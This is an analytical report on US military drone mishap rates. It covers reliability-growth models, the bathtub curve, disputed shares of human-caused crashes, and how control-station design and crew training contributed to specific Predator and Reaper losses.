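The same idea applies more cleanly to software, because a fault in a program causes a failure every time the program meets the same conditions, whereas a worn part may fail today or next month. If a programmer corrects the fault properly, it never causes another failure. In 1996 Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield used these properties to derive an upper limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on how often each fault shows up.

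Suppose a program starts with N faults, and programmers remove each one perfectly the first time it causes a failure. If a fault causes failures at a rate of φ per hour, the chance that it has not yet appeared after T hours is e^(−φT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is then φe^(−φT). This contribution is small for very frequent faults, which have almost certainly been found by then, and for very rare ones, which hardly ever cause a failure. It is largest at φ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. The expected failure rate from all N faults after T hours is therefore at most N/(eT).

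With 100 faults, for example, the limit is about 37 failures per 100,000 hours after the first 100,000 hours, and 3.7 after a million. The limit halves with each doubling of use, which is faster than the drones' mishap rate fell, though the real failure rate may be far below the limit. It can be calculated without fitting a curve or assuming a shape, but someone has to estimate N, the number of faults at the start.

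The drone record can't contradict the bound, because the bound allows any observed rate if N, the number of initial faults, is large enough. In fiscal 2017 the Reaper had about 2.1 mishaps per 100,000 hours after roughly 1.2 million hours of flying. Under the bound, that rate would require at least 69 initial faults, which isn't absurd for an aircraft, its ground station and its software together.

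The curve fits the mishap numbers much better than its assumptions fit the way drones fail. A crash doesn't remove its cause from the rest of the fleet unless someone identifies the cause and modifies every other aircraft. Replacement parts wear out too, and one pilot's misjudged landing doesn't prevent the next pilot from making the same mistake. Yu describes a fuel problem on the Sperwer, a drone that Canadian forces flew in Afghanistan, in which fuel vaporised in high heat and disrupted the engine. A problem like that returns every summer until engineers redesign the fuel system.

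The bound holds only while the pattern of use stays the same, because a new mission can expose faults that years of earlier flying did not.

### The bathtub curve and the Sperwer

Maintenance engineers often expect failure rates to follow a bathtub curve, which falls steeply as faulty parts fail and users learn, stays flat for a long time, and then rises as the equipment wears out. Yu used this curve as the framework for studying the Sperwer, a 350-kilogram reconnaissance drone that lands by parachute. Canada's army took the Sperwer to Afghanistan in October 2003, and the air force began keeping full records when it took over in March 2006. Full records are therefore missing for the first two and a half years, when a bathtub curve falls most.

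Between March 2006 and July 2008 the Sperwer flew 3,090 hours and had 24 accidents in the three most serious Canadian categories, or nearly 780 per 100,000 hours. Those categories cover more than the American Class A, so this rate isn't comparable with the Predator's. Yu fitted a straight line to the monthly accident rates and found a slight decline that was not statistically significant.

Monthly figures put the Sperwer fleet's accident rate at about 990 per 100,000 flight hours in the first twelve months, 500 in the next twelve, and 1,210 in the last five. The fleet had 14 accidents in its first 1,503 flight hours and 10 in the remaining 1,587, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yu regarded this slight improvement as consistent with a bathtub curve, and the staff who managed the Sperwer placed the aircraft early in the flat part of that curve. The data are also consistent with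 a power law, a decline to a floor, or no change at all.

None of the drones in Yu's study had been in service long enough to show the rise at the end of the curve. The Reaper's later record contains two possible signs of it. Its mishap rate jumped in fiscal 2015 but fell back the next year, which would not happen if wear were the cause. In fiscal 2023 it had ten Class A and B mishaps combined, more than any other Air Force aircraft type, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). One bad year is not enough to establish a wear-out phase, and a later section considers other reasons for the stalled improvement.

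The curve is also hard to apply to a whole fleet. It describes how equipment fails as it ages, while the mishap tables combine the hours flown by aircraft of every age. If an air force keeps buying new drones, some may have early failures while others have worn parts, and the fleet rate may show neither pattern clearly.

### Did the flying itself make the drones safer?

A curve fitted against flight hours does not separate the effect of flying more from the effects of other changes made in the same years. More flying plausibly helped, because each flight gives crews practice and can reveal a fault. But the Air Force also bought new versions of its drones, rebuilt equipment, changed its training and moved to different missions.

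Air Force explanations of the decline differ. Air Force Times reported in 2018 that mishap rates fell sharply as operators got more practice and hours increased, and then levelled out. In an earlier Air & Space Forces Magazine report, Ken Pascoe, a systems safety engineer at the Safety Center, credited redesign and re-engineering. Both explanations fit a falling curve, so we can't use the curve to choose between them.

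A curve based on calendar time fits the Predator's mishap rate about as well as one based on flight hours. If the rate had fallen by 20 percent every year from 52.8 in fiscal 2001, it would have reached about 4.3 in the early 2010s, as it actually did. It would have been 22 in 2005 and 17 in 2006, when the actual rates were 24.4 and 8.7. The calendar curve is therefore closer than the hours curve for 2005 and further off for 2006. Their forecasts differ most when use changes suddenly. If a fleet flies four times as much next year, the hours curve predicts a large drop in the rate, while the calendar curve predicts the usual 20 percent.

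A change in conditions can also raise the failure rate. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test in the cold, improve, and then test in the heat, where it may fail more often despite having fewer faults. The Sperwer may have had a similar problem in Afghanistan, where thin, hot air reduces lift and engine power. Yu found that two-thirds of its accidents happened between March and August. But the records cover three springs and only two autumns, and 55 percent of the flying took place between March and August. After adjusting for the amount of flying, the difference between the seasons is small enough to be chance.

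Longer missions could also have lowered the drones' mishap rates, and without yearly flight counts nobody can separate this effect from real gains in safety.

The Department of Defense handbook defines reliability growth as improvement that comes from corrective action in design, operation, maintenance or manufacturing. It allows a curve to be extended only if the test conditions and the engineering effort stay the same. Pan and colleagues apply this definition of growth to AI systems, where a repair may mean retraining a model or tightening the limits on what it may do. Flight hours therefore matter because they reveal faults, and the failure rate falls only if someone then acts on them.

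Two episodes in the drone record favour that view over a simple effect of hours. The Hunter's accident rate dropped steeply after engineers stopped to rework the aircraft, when it had flown only a few thousand hours. The Reaper's total hours more than quadrupled between the end of fiscal 2012 and the end of fiscal 2017, and the fitted curve implies that its rate should have halved, from about 4.5 in 2010–12 to 2.3 in 2013–17. The actual rate was 2.7 in both periods. The 2010–12 rate is based on seven mishaps, so there may have been a modest decline, but over a million more hours of flying the rate did not fall as much as the curve implies.

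## What caused the crashes, and did the causes change?

Researchers have used investigation reports to sort drone mishaps by cause, and their estimates of the share with human causes range from 17 to 80 percent. The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted differently and partly, it seems, because the causes of Predator crashes changed.

### How investigators assign causes

The Air Force usually sends two boards to investigate a Class A mishap. A safety board looks for causes in order to prevent a repeat. An accident board then gathers more evidence and writes a public report, in which its president gives an opinion on the cause. According to *Birds of Prey*, an Air Force study of Predator crashes (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007), accident boards normally blame equipment failure, operator error or both.

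For more detail on the human side, investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell based it on the work of James Reason, who pictured an organisation's defences against accidents as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. HFACS has four levels:

- Unsafe acts are the errors and violations that lead directly to the accident, such as a slip in a practised skill, a bad decision, a misperception or a broken rule.
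- Preconditions are the circumstances that make an unsafe act more likely, such as fatigue, poor communication or a confusing screen.
- Unsafe supervision covers failures by the people in charge of the crew, for example leaving a known problem uncorrected.
- Organisational influences include purchasing decisions, procedures and the general climate of the organisation.

The original scheme divides these levels into 19 categories, and the Defense Department's version adds finer codes called nanocodes. An investigator can give one mishap several codes, on several levels, or none at all. Until 2006 the Air Force Safety Center used an older list of about 360 elements, which its analysts weighted from 4 (causal) down to 0 (present but not a factor). In the 30 Predator mishaps that Nullmeyer and colleagues studied, analysts cited written procedures more often than any other element, rating them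 as causal in five mishaps and contributing in six. A mishap's "human factor" may therefore be a flawed manual.

A crash that Jaussi and Hoffmann describe shows how much judgment it takes to code a mishap's cause. In June 2016 a crew in Nevada took over a Reaper flying at 8,500 feet and, without realising it, engaged an autopilot setting with a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. The aircraft began to climb. The pilot took this for a malfunction and gave a command that switched off both the autopilot and the automatic stall protection, then went back to the handover checklist. The Reaper stalled and spiralled into the ground. The board coded the mishap as task misprioritisation, a type of decision error. Another investigator might have added a precondition, since a single command had switched off the stall protection.

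In March 2013 a crew flying a Predator over Afghanistan agreed with a weather technician to stay up to 30 minutes past the recommended departure time, because a nearby base expected an attack. Lightning hit the ground within 10 nautical miles. The crew left half an hour later, and the Predator flew into cloud and crashed. The board concluded that lightning had struck it and found no human factors. Jaussi and Hoffmann point out that someone could trace such a decision to organisational climate, since a crew on the ground risks nothing by staying.

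In *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (2013), Air Force major Taranto cites David Woods's view that the label "human error" hides more than it reveals about how a system fails. Taranto instead adopts Reason's definition, which treats error as a symptom of underlying weaknesses.

### Why the estimates disagree

The Pentagon's 2003 study of drone reliability gave the lowest estimate, finding human error in 17 percent of mishaps. Adams (2005) compared that figure with an Air Force review by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, who found human factors in 133 of 221 mishaps (60 percent) across the services and in 79 percent of the Air Force's mishaps.

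Several other studies concentrated on the Air Force's armed drones. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, covered Predators along with other military types. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) examined the Predator's near misses as well as its mishaps. Giese, Carr and Chahl (2013) coded accident board reports on both Predators and Reapers. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) used reports on medium and large drones from nine accident investigation organisations.

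| Study | Sample | Years | Severity | Share with human causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon reliability study | U.S. military drones | to 2003 | not specified | 17% |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | 221 mishaps, all services | 1994–2003 | $20,000 or more | 60% |
| Same, Air Force only | about 43 mishaps, mostly Predators | 1994–2003 | $20,000 or more | 79% |
| Williams | 12 Predator mishaps | 1999–2003 | Class A | 67% |
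| Nullmeyer and colleagues | 15 Predator mishaps | 1997–2003 | Class A | 40% (operators) |
| Nullmeyer and colleagues | 15 Predator mishaps | 2004–06 | Class A | 80% (operators) |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 54 Predator mishaps, 41 near misses | 1997–2005 | $20,000 or more, plus near misses | 50.5% (crew) |
| Giese, Carr and Chahl | 52 Predator and Reaper mishaps | 2004–12 | Class A | 42% |
| Grindley and colleagues | 77 medium or large drone accidents | 12 years to 2024 | mixed | 55% |

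Williams's sample was 15 Air Force mishaps, of which 12 involved the Predator and three the Global Hawk. The 67 percent figure is 8 of the 12 Predator mishaps. Later writers often misdescribe the sample as 15 Predator mishaps.

The share of accidents involving human factors depends heavily on which drones a study covers. Williams found human factors in 67 percent of Predator accidents but in only 47 percent for the Army's Hunter, 28 percent for the Navy's Pioneer and 21 percent for the Army's Shadow. Predator pilots flew with a stick and pedals and landed by looking through a camera. The Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically, so its crews had fewer chances to make a mistake, although the landing system contributed to a quarter of its accidents. Across all 310 accidents in Williams's data, including the Global Hawk's, the human share is 31 percent, because 239 of them involved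 Pioneers. A study of every service's drones can therefore produce a low figure even if most Predator crashes involved human error.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a human cause. Williams kept maintenance errors separate, reasoning that mechanics are not part of the flight crew. Tvaryanas and Thompson's 50.5 percent is the share of events in which crew members failed, while the earlier 79 percent for the Air Force covers human factors of any kind. That difference and the 41 near misses probably explain much of the drop between the two studies, which used the same scheme on overlapping sets of mishaps. The Pentagon's figure may be a share of failures rather than mishaps, since Nullmeyer and colleagues describe its Predator result as 16 percent of all sources of system failure. A count of failures would include equipment faults that never led to a crash, which would lower the human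 share.

Secondhand accounts of the review of 221 mishaps also disagree. Adams gives its figure as 60.2 percent, while Nullmeyer and colleagues give 68 percent.

Many crashes have more than one cause, and some researchers count them all. Williams attributed eight Predator mishaps to human factors, five to aircraft failure and two to maintenance, a total of 15 labels for 12 crashes. If he had given each crash only one label, the human share could have been anywhere from 42 to 67 percent, depending on which label he chose for crashes with more than one. The low end is close to the 40 percent that Nullmeyer and colleagues report for main causes over nearly the same years.

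Counting causes instead of crashes gives yet another figure. *An Analysis of Human Causal Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Accidents* (Oncu) identified 287 causal factors in 68 accidents and classed 65 percent of them as human. By that method, a crash with one broken part and four human factors counts as 80 percent human.

Differences in the damage threshold can't be the main reason for the spread, because the studies limited to Class A mishaps still range from 40 to 80 percent. A lower threshold should, however, bring in more crew errors, such as bad landings that only bend the landing gear.

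Differences in judgment between individual coders also do not seem large enough to explain it. Taranto had two specialists recode a sample of Predator and Reaper mishaps and found moderate to good agreement with the original investigators' codes. But all of those mishaps had already been classed as human-error cases, so the check does not show how well coders agree on whether a crash had a human cause.

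### From mechanical failure to operator error

The years a study covers also matter, because the causes of Predator crashes changed. Nullmeyer and colleagues split the 30 Class A mishaps they had found through fiscal 2006 into two equal groups, the first from 1997 to 2003 and the second from 2004 to 2006.

Flight International, an aviation magazine, reported the result as a complete reversal, with mechanical causes in 12 of the first 15 crashes and human causes in 12 of the last 15. But in the paper itself, Nullmeyer and colleagues attribute only nine of the early mishaps to equipment and six to operators, based on the Safety Center's summaries. They attribute one of the later mishaps to equipment, two to maintenance workers and 12 to operators.

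These shares don't show whether crews were making more mistakes per hour, because the human share of crashes rises when equipment failures fall, even if crews make mistakes at the same rate. To answer that, we need hourly rates, which we can estimate from published figures. The paper gives 23 mishaps per 100,000 hours for the early period, which implies about 65,000 hours, and the Safety Center's totals leave about 135,000 hours for the later one.

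The early rates depend on which count of operator mishaps we use. A chart in the paper gives a third count, with nine early mishaps related to operations. The table shows mishaps per 100,000 flight hours.

| Early operator mishaps | Operators, 1997–2003 | Operators, 2004–06 | All other causes, 1997–2003 | All other causes, 2004–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at most (Flight International) | 4.6 at most | 8.9 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
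| 6 (paper's text) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| 9 (paper's chart) | 13.8 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

Equipment and maintenance mishaps became much rarer on every version. On the paper's main count they fell by more than four-fifths, and chance would produce a fall that large less than 1 percent of the time. Tom Cassidy, who ran the aircraft division at General Atomics, told Flight International that Predators had often flown up to 50,000 combat hours without a mishap from a material failure. His claim is plausible for 2004–06, when the fleet had one equipment mishap in about 135,000 hours, but less so for the earlier years, when it had one roughly every 7,000 hours.

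The rate of operator mishaps might have doubled, stayed level or dropped by a third, depending on which count is used. The main count, which shows almost no change, seems the most reasonable because it assigns one main cause to each crash in both periods. Even a doubling would be weak evidence that crews were getting worse, because if the true rate had been constant, chance would have split the mishaps between the two periods at least that unevenly about one time in four.

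Using a chi-square test, Nullmeyer and colleagues found that the shift towards operator error had less than a 2 percent probability of arising by chance. An exact test is safer for samples this small, and it gives about 6 percent on the main count. The shift is probably real, but 30 crashes are too few to be certain.

### The missing mishaps

The Safety Center's table lists about 42 Predator mishaps through fiscal 2006, and the study lists 30. Later revisions to the Safety Center's counts may explain some of the gap, but no published account reconciles the two figures.

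Even if all 12 of the missing mishaps had equipment or maintenance causes and happened in 2004–06, the rate for those causes would still have fallen, from about 14 to 11 per 100,000 hours. The decline would be far smaller, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

The 12 missing mishaps could determine whether the operator error rate rose or fell. If all 12 were later operator errors, the rate would have nearly doubled, from about 9 to 18, but if most were early operator errors, it would have fallen substantially. The safest reading is that equipment failures fell sharply, while it is unknown whether operator errors became more or less common per hour.

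### What a falling total can hide

The total Predator mishap rate roughly halved between the two periods, from 23 to about 11 per 100,000 hours. On the paper's main count, nearly all of the drop came from fewer mishaps caused by equipment and maintenance. Operators caused mishaps about as often per hour as before, which the total rate alone does not show.

The contrast is sharper in Flight International's figures, where the total mishap rate halved while the rate of human-caused mishaps rose from at most 5 to about 9 per 100,000 hours. A falling total can hide an increase in mishaps from one cause if mishaps from another cause fall faster.

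The causes can also change within a single category while its rate stays level. Every Class A landing mishap in the study occurred in 2004–06, when the number of Predator crews more than doubled. Most involved a bounced landing that damaged the landing gear and camera housing enough to reach the Class A cost threshold. The operator rate looks level across the two periods, but part of the 2004–06 rate came from a kind of crash the fleet hadn't had before.

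The split by cause would also have helped a forecaster in 2006. Equipment and maintenance mishaps were down to about 2 per 100,000 hours, so eliminating them would still have left the total at about 9. Any further large improvement had to come from fewer operator errors.

That improvement did come. The Predator's total mishap rate was 4.3 in fiscal 2010–14, so even if operators caused every remaining mishap, they were causing them at less than half their 2004–06 rate. *Training Interventions to Reduce Air Force Predator Mishaps* (Nullmeyer and Montijo, 2009) documents the start of this decline. In fiscal 2007–08, after the Air Force refocused crew training at the end of 2006, fewer mishaps were due to operator error, although the total number rose.

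The study by Giese, Carr and Chahl suggests the same. They found human error in 42 percent of 52 mishaps from 2004 to 2012 (about 22) and named the operator as the main cause in 59 percent of those (about 13). Nullmeyer and colleagues had already attributed 12 mishaps to operators by the end of 2006. If the 52 include those 12 and both teams classified them the same way, human error accounted for only about 10 of the other 37 crashes, or 27 percent. This is a rough check because the 52 are only some of the Class A mishaps in the Safety Center's tables for those years.

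The smooth decline in the Predator's total combined at least two declines that happened at different times. Equipment failures dropped first, and operator errors dropped several years later, after the fleet had flown about 200,000 hours. A single learning curve fitted to the total in 2006 would have extrapolated mostly from repairs to the aircraft, even though by then operators caused most of the remaining crashes.

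## How far were control stations or crew training to blame?

Nullmeyer and colleagues attributed 12 of the 15 Predator crashes in fiscal 2004–06 to operators. Many of those operators were new to the drone, and their control station gave them much less information than a cockpit would. More training was the remedy if inexperience was the main problem, but if the station was the main problem, better-trained crews would keep making the same mistakes, though less often, until engineers redesigned it.

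### What a crew on the ground misses

A pilot on board can notice a loss of speed before looking at an instrument. The wind noise drops, the controls go slack, and many aircraft begin to shake shortly before a stall, when the wings no longer produce enough lift. A Predator or Reaper crew gets none of these cues and has to notice the loss of speed by paying attention to the numbers and warnings at the station.

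Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) linked some Air Force mishaps to instruments, sensory feedback and automation that produced "channelized attention", in which an operator focuses on one thing and misses others. Of the 30 crashes that Nullmeyer and colleagues studied, analysts rated channelized attention a cause of four and a contributing factor in five more.

Landing adds two problems. The camera's narrow view cuts off the ground moving past at the edges of vision, which a pilot on board uses to judge height and drift. The pilot also sees the effect of each stick movement late, because the command has to travel to the aircraft and the picture has to travel back. A pilot who corrects again before seeing the effect of the first correction overcorrects, then has to reverse and may overshoot the other way. Pilots call this pilot-induced oscillation, and it came up often in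 investigations of Predator landing mishaps.

Controls can also work differently depending on the mode the system is in. For example, an aircraft stays level while the pilot reads a checklist if the autopilot is holding altitude, but it may not if the autopilot is off. Williams describes an accident with the Army's Hunter drone in which a ground crew member had switched off the autopilot. No display showed its status, and the pilot, who normally flew with it on, did not notice.

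A Reaper crash in Nevada in December 2012 happened in a similar way. U.S. Air Force investigators found that someone had set up the throttle wrongly. When the pilot turned off altitude hold with the throttle lever short of fully forward, the engine produced reverse thrust. The pilot mistook this for engine trouble, headed back early and let the aircraft slow until it stalled. The flight was part of a course at the Air Force's Weapons School, which trains expert crews.

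### A demonstrator bought in numbers

The Predator reached the Air Force as an "advanced concept technology demonstration", a type of programme meant to get promising equipment to users quickly. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite Tvaryanas and Thompson's view that this speed affected the design of the control station, the purchase of manuals and the first training courses. Giese, Carr and Chahl concluded that wartime demand led the Air Force to order early test versions in large numbers.

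The station, the manuals and the training were therefore immature at the same time and for the same reason. A crew that crashed in 2000 may have had an awkward console, an incomplete checklist and little practice, and an investigator could reasonably have blamed any of the three. Williams concluded in 2004 that analyzing the interfaces and procedures could have predicted many of the accidents in the military's records. A year later Anthony Tvaryanas, the Air Force researcher behind several of the mishap studies, told Aviation Today that drones still needed standards for components, training and interfaces like those for crewed aircraft.

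Analysts' coding of mishap causes gives a rough measure of how often they blamed the control station. In 1997–2003 they named an interface problem as a cause in four of the six operator mishaps. In 2004–06 they named equipment as a cause in only three operator mishaps, although the fleet flew about twice as many hours. The rate of operator mishaps with an interface or equipment cause fell from about 6 to 2 per 100,000 hours, while the rate of those without one rose from about 3 to 7. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

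Some of the apparent shift from equipment problems to operator error may also reflect a change in which factor analysts put first. They still listed interface problems as a cause or major contributing factor in almost half of the 2004–06 mishaps, but usually as contributing to an operator's error.

### The Reaper stall in Nevada, June 2016

The crew in the June 2016 stall was experienced. The pilot had 767 hours on the Reaper, 451 of them as an instructor, and the sensor operator had 2,407. They were on a one-hour flight to prepare the aircraft for a Weapons School student, according to the U.S. Air Force investigation.

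After taking over from the launch crew, the Reaper's crew had to update the route the aircraft would fly if it lost its link. That setting shared a menu with several others, and sending a change to one sent them all. One was a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet, which neither crew member had noticed. The Reaper was flying at 8,500 feet with the autopilot holding altitude. In that mode, the autopilot is designed to fly at the commanded altitude or the minimum altitude, whichever is higher, so the aircraft climbed.

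| Seconds after the climb began | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 | Near 8,900 feet, the sensor operator remarks that they are climbing. The pilot commands the landing configuration to stop the climb. |
| 34 | The pilot realises that the minimum altitude caused the climb, and cuts power from about 30 percent to 6 percent to avoid gaining speed on the way down. The aircraft has already slowed to its stall speed. |
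| 46 | The crew resets the minimum altitude to 8,000 feet. The aircraft has slowed by another 9 knots. |
| 56 | The pilot notices the low speed and raises power to 97 percent. |
| 88 | The Reaper hits the ground. |

The landing configuration stopped the climb and switched off the automatic control of altitude and airspeed, along with the stall protection. It also held the nose at its current angle, 9.5 degrees up, and cut engine power from 100 percent to about 30 percent, the manual throttle setting. An aircraft with its nose up and little power soon stalls. The control station showed a yellow warning, then a red one with a sound. The pilot told investigators that the handover checklist had been the priority at that moment.

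The board president blamed the pilot for putting the checklist first, missing the warnings and not starting the stall recovery procedure in time. The crew's failure to keep track of the aircraft's situation contributed. Engineers found that every system had worked normally, and the president did not name the design as a cause.

But a check for malfunctions won't catch a design that works as intended and still misleads its users. The menu sent a value the crew had not meant to send, and a single command removed the stall protection mid-climb. The rules also did not require the two crews to discuss preset minimum altitudes at handover. Jaussi and Hoffmann use the crash to show how hard it is to recognise a stall from the ground.

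Both crew members in this case were qualified instructors, which counts against lack of basic training as an explanation. Lack of recent practice is harder to rule out, because the pilot had flown the Reaper for only 31.5 hours in the previous 90 days.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales, April 2006

U.S. Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper, near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. General Atomics built the aircraft and supplied the pilot. The investigation, summarised in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), found that the console was unsafe and the pilot was unprepared.

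The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a "condition lever". On the console in control of the aircraft, this lever worked the engine:

- Forward opened the fuel valve.
- The middle position closed the valve and stopped the engine.
- Back turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag.

On the camera operator's console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, where it locked the iris. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could move control of the aircraft to the camera operator's console, and its lever would start controlling the engine from whatever position it was in. The checklist therefore included a step for the pilot to match the levers before switching consoles.

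That night the pilot's console froze. The pilot telephoned an instructor in a building across the ramp, then switched consoles without using the checklist, with the second lever still in the middle position. The fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

The second console made the mistake hard to find. It did not normally display engine data, because camera operators had no use for them. The same tone sounded for every kind of fault, and the other warnings appeared on a crowded screen in no order of urgency. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why, and could not tell whether the second console had frozen too. It had not, and the National Transportation Safety Board judged that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. The drone crashed within 100 yards of a house without hurting anyone.

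The board gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. Border Protection had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The board's list of contributing factors included repeated console freezes that nobody had fixed. The station's log recorded nine in three months, including two before take-off on the day of the crash. Staff treated them as routine and restarted the system. Before the last flight they also swapped the main circuit boards of the two consoles, which could simply have moved the fault to the backup.

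The board's statement of probable cause does not mention the lever, although elsewhere in the same letter the board wrote that giving one lever two functions could create an unsafe condition. The board knew of an almost identical case from July 2004, when the engine of a similar Coast Guard drone stopped after its crew switched operating positions. The same design flaw stopped the engine in both cases, but the Coast Guard crew saved its aircraft by restarting the engine.

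Total flight hours can be a misleading measure of training. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator but only 27 on the Predator B. The older drone's console has no condition lever, the control that mattered here, so those 519 hours gave no practice with it. The training records also did not show which emergency procedures the pilot had practised.

The board made 17 recommendations to Border Protection. Five called for design changes to the aircraft or its station, and another asked the agency to find and fix the cause of the console freezes. Two dealt with pilot training. After the crash, designers proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers' positions did not match. By October 2007 the board could not judge whether the change worked, because Border Protection and General Atomics had not released the details it had requested.

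In March 2016, ten years after Nogales, an Air Force crew lost an older Predator model in a similar way. After losing the data link, the crew switched to a second console whose throttle was at idle. The Air Force investigation found that the drone was receiving commands again, but that the data coming back from it soon stopped. The crew believed that the link had failed in both directions and that the drone was flying its automatic emergency route. Instead, the idle throttle setting made it descend until it hit the ground. Regardless of what happened to the Predator B redesign, Air Force crews flying the older drone could still make much the same mistake.

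### New crews and a falling mishap rate

Predator crews became less experienced as the fleet grew. According to Nullmeyer and colleagues, early pilots had served at least two tours on another aircraft, and sensor operators usually had at least two earlier assignments. By about 2006 the average pilot had served one tour, and at least half of new sensor operators came straight from basic training. The number of students taking the Predator teamwork course rose from about 60 a year to 216 in fiscal 2006. The descriptions of crew experience come from trainers' interviews and observations, not from personnel records.

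Lt. Col. Robert Herz, one of Nullmeyer's co-authors, re-examined the Predator's record in a 2008 doctoral dissertation and linked the growing number of operator errors to inexperience. In an email quoted in Fox News' *Human Error Behind Most Predator Crashes*, Herz wrote that the Air Force had sent pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required".

Crew inexperience fits the timing of the mishaps up to 2006, but it fits later years less well. Predator flight hours rose from about 41,000 in fiscal 2005 to 187,393 in fiscal 2009. The Air Force had to train many new crews, yet the mishap rate fell from just under 11 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2004–06, by Nullmeyer and colleagues' count, to 6.9 in fiscal 2009. If inexperience had been the dominant cause of crashes, the rate should have risen.

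Inexperience could still have mattered if something else improved faster. Equipment had become more reliable by then, and the Air Force had refocused its teamwork training at the end of 2006. Nullmeyer and Montijo found a drop in operator-error mishaps afterwards. This is the most direct before-and-after evidence for training, but it has no comparison group. The Air Force also changed the training just after an unusually bad run of operator errors, when some improvement was likely anyway.

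Studies of error types also seem to point to training, but the evidence is ambiguous. Jaussi and Hoffmann report that three studies of Predator or Reaper mishaps all found skill-based errors to be the most common crew errors, followed by decision errors and then perception errors. An analysis of more than 16,000 accidents in crewed aircraft found the same order. But a skill-based error in HFACS is a slip in a practised routine, such as a missed checklist step, and even a highly trained pilot can make one. A console that requires more steps or hides their results gives crews more chances to make such slips.

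The ranking of error types may not hold for every service. Williams cites an Army study in which decision errors appeared in 33 percent of human-error accidents and skill-based errors in 22 percent. There were only 18 such accidents, so the difference is between about six accidents and four.

### A trial of extra training

*Training Interventions to Reduce Predator Crew Errors* (Montijo, Kaiser and colleagues, 2010) describes a better-controlled test, which followed 540 students in 27 Predator classes over 18 months. After three baseline classes, every other class received extra training, and the classes in between served as controls. The instructors who graded the students did not know which classes had received the extra training.

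All 13 classes in the training group took part in a two-hour discussion of real Predator mishaps. Later classes also worked through online case histories, then a multitasking game, and finally a computer simulation in which pilots and sensor operators handled a stressful flying task together. Instructors then assessed every student in a simulated emergency and on the last training flight.

Students who had taken the mishap discussion received slightly higher ratings than the controls, usually by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They also received fewer negative comments. Those who had all four kinds of training received even fewer, and both differences from the controls were statistically significant.

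The evidence is weaker than those tests suggest. Classes that had both the mishap discussion and the online case histories did not differ significantly from the controls, which is odd if the discussion alone helped. The tests also seem to have compared eight pairs of percentages, for four skills on each of two missions, all from the same students. Several of the researchers worked for the company that taught the Air Force's teamwork course, so they had an interest in the result.

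Sensor operators gained more than pilots, who had all flown other aircraft, as one would expect if inexperience was part of the problem. But the trial did not measure mishaps. Montijo and colleagues expected that measuring them would take several years.

### Automatic landing

A delayed picture and a narrow view do the most harm during landing, and automatic landing removes that task from the pilot. The Army's two main drones in the early 2000s handled takeoff and landing differently. A pilot standing beside the runway flew the Hunter's takeoffs and landings with a hand-held controller like those used for model aircraft. When the drone flew towards the pilot, its left and right were the reverse of the pilot's. The Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically.

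In the records that Williams analysed, about seven of the 32 Hunter accidents involved the runway pilot having trouble landing, and another three involved take-off errors. The Shadow had neither problem, but its landing system contributed to about six of its 24 accidents. Landing problems were involved in a similar share of both drones' accidents, about 22 percent for the Hunter and 25 percent for the Shadow.

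These are shares of accidents, so they can't show which method was safer per landing. The two drones also differed in size and speed. A better test would compare mishaps per landing for Reapers landing automatically and Reapers landing under a pilot's control. The Safety Center's yearly tables give flight hours but not the number of landings, so they can't be used to calculate those rates.

In 2005 the Air Force assigned trained pilots to its large drones, according to Aviation Today, while the other services generally used enlisted operators who were not pilots. Yet human factors played a part in a larger share of accidents with the Air Force's Predator than with the Army's Shadow. This doesn't show that pilot training was useless, because Predator pilots had to land by hand and Shadow operators did not.

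Automation doesn't remove the need for training, either. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. An operator who rarely has to take over gets little practice at it, and in the 2016 stall the trouble began when the pilot took over.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

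Crew training can prevent more mishaps when the control station is poorly designed. Suppose a fleet has 9 operator mishaps per 100,000 hours. Extra training alone would cut that to 4, a redesigned station alone to 3, and both together to 2. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Training alone would prevent 5 of the 9 mishaps and the redesign alone would prevent 6, which adds up to more than 9. Once the station is redesigned, the same training prevents only one more mishap. So no fixed share of the blame belongs to training, because the number of mishaps it can prevent depends on the station.

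The Nogales crash shows this in a single case. An interlock between the levers or a pilot who followed the checklist would probably have prevented it, and an instructor in the room might have too.

Tvaryanas and Maupin (2013) studied Predator and Reaper mishaps from fiscal years 2006–11 to see how differences between the drones affected crews using a common control station. Such a comparison can separate the effect of the aircraft from other effects, but it can't separate the effect of the station from that of crew training, because the Air Force provided both the station and the crews.

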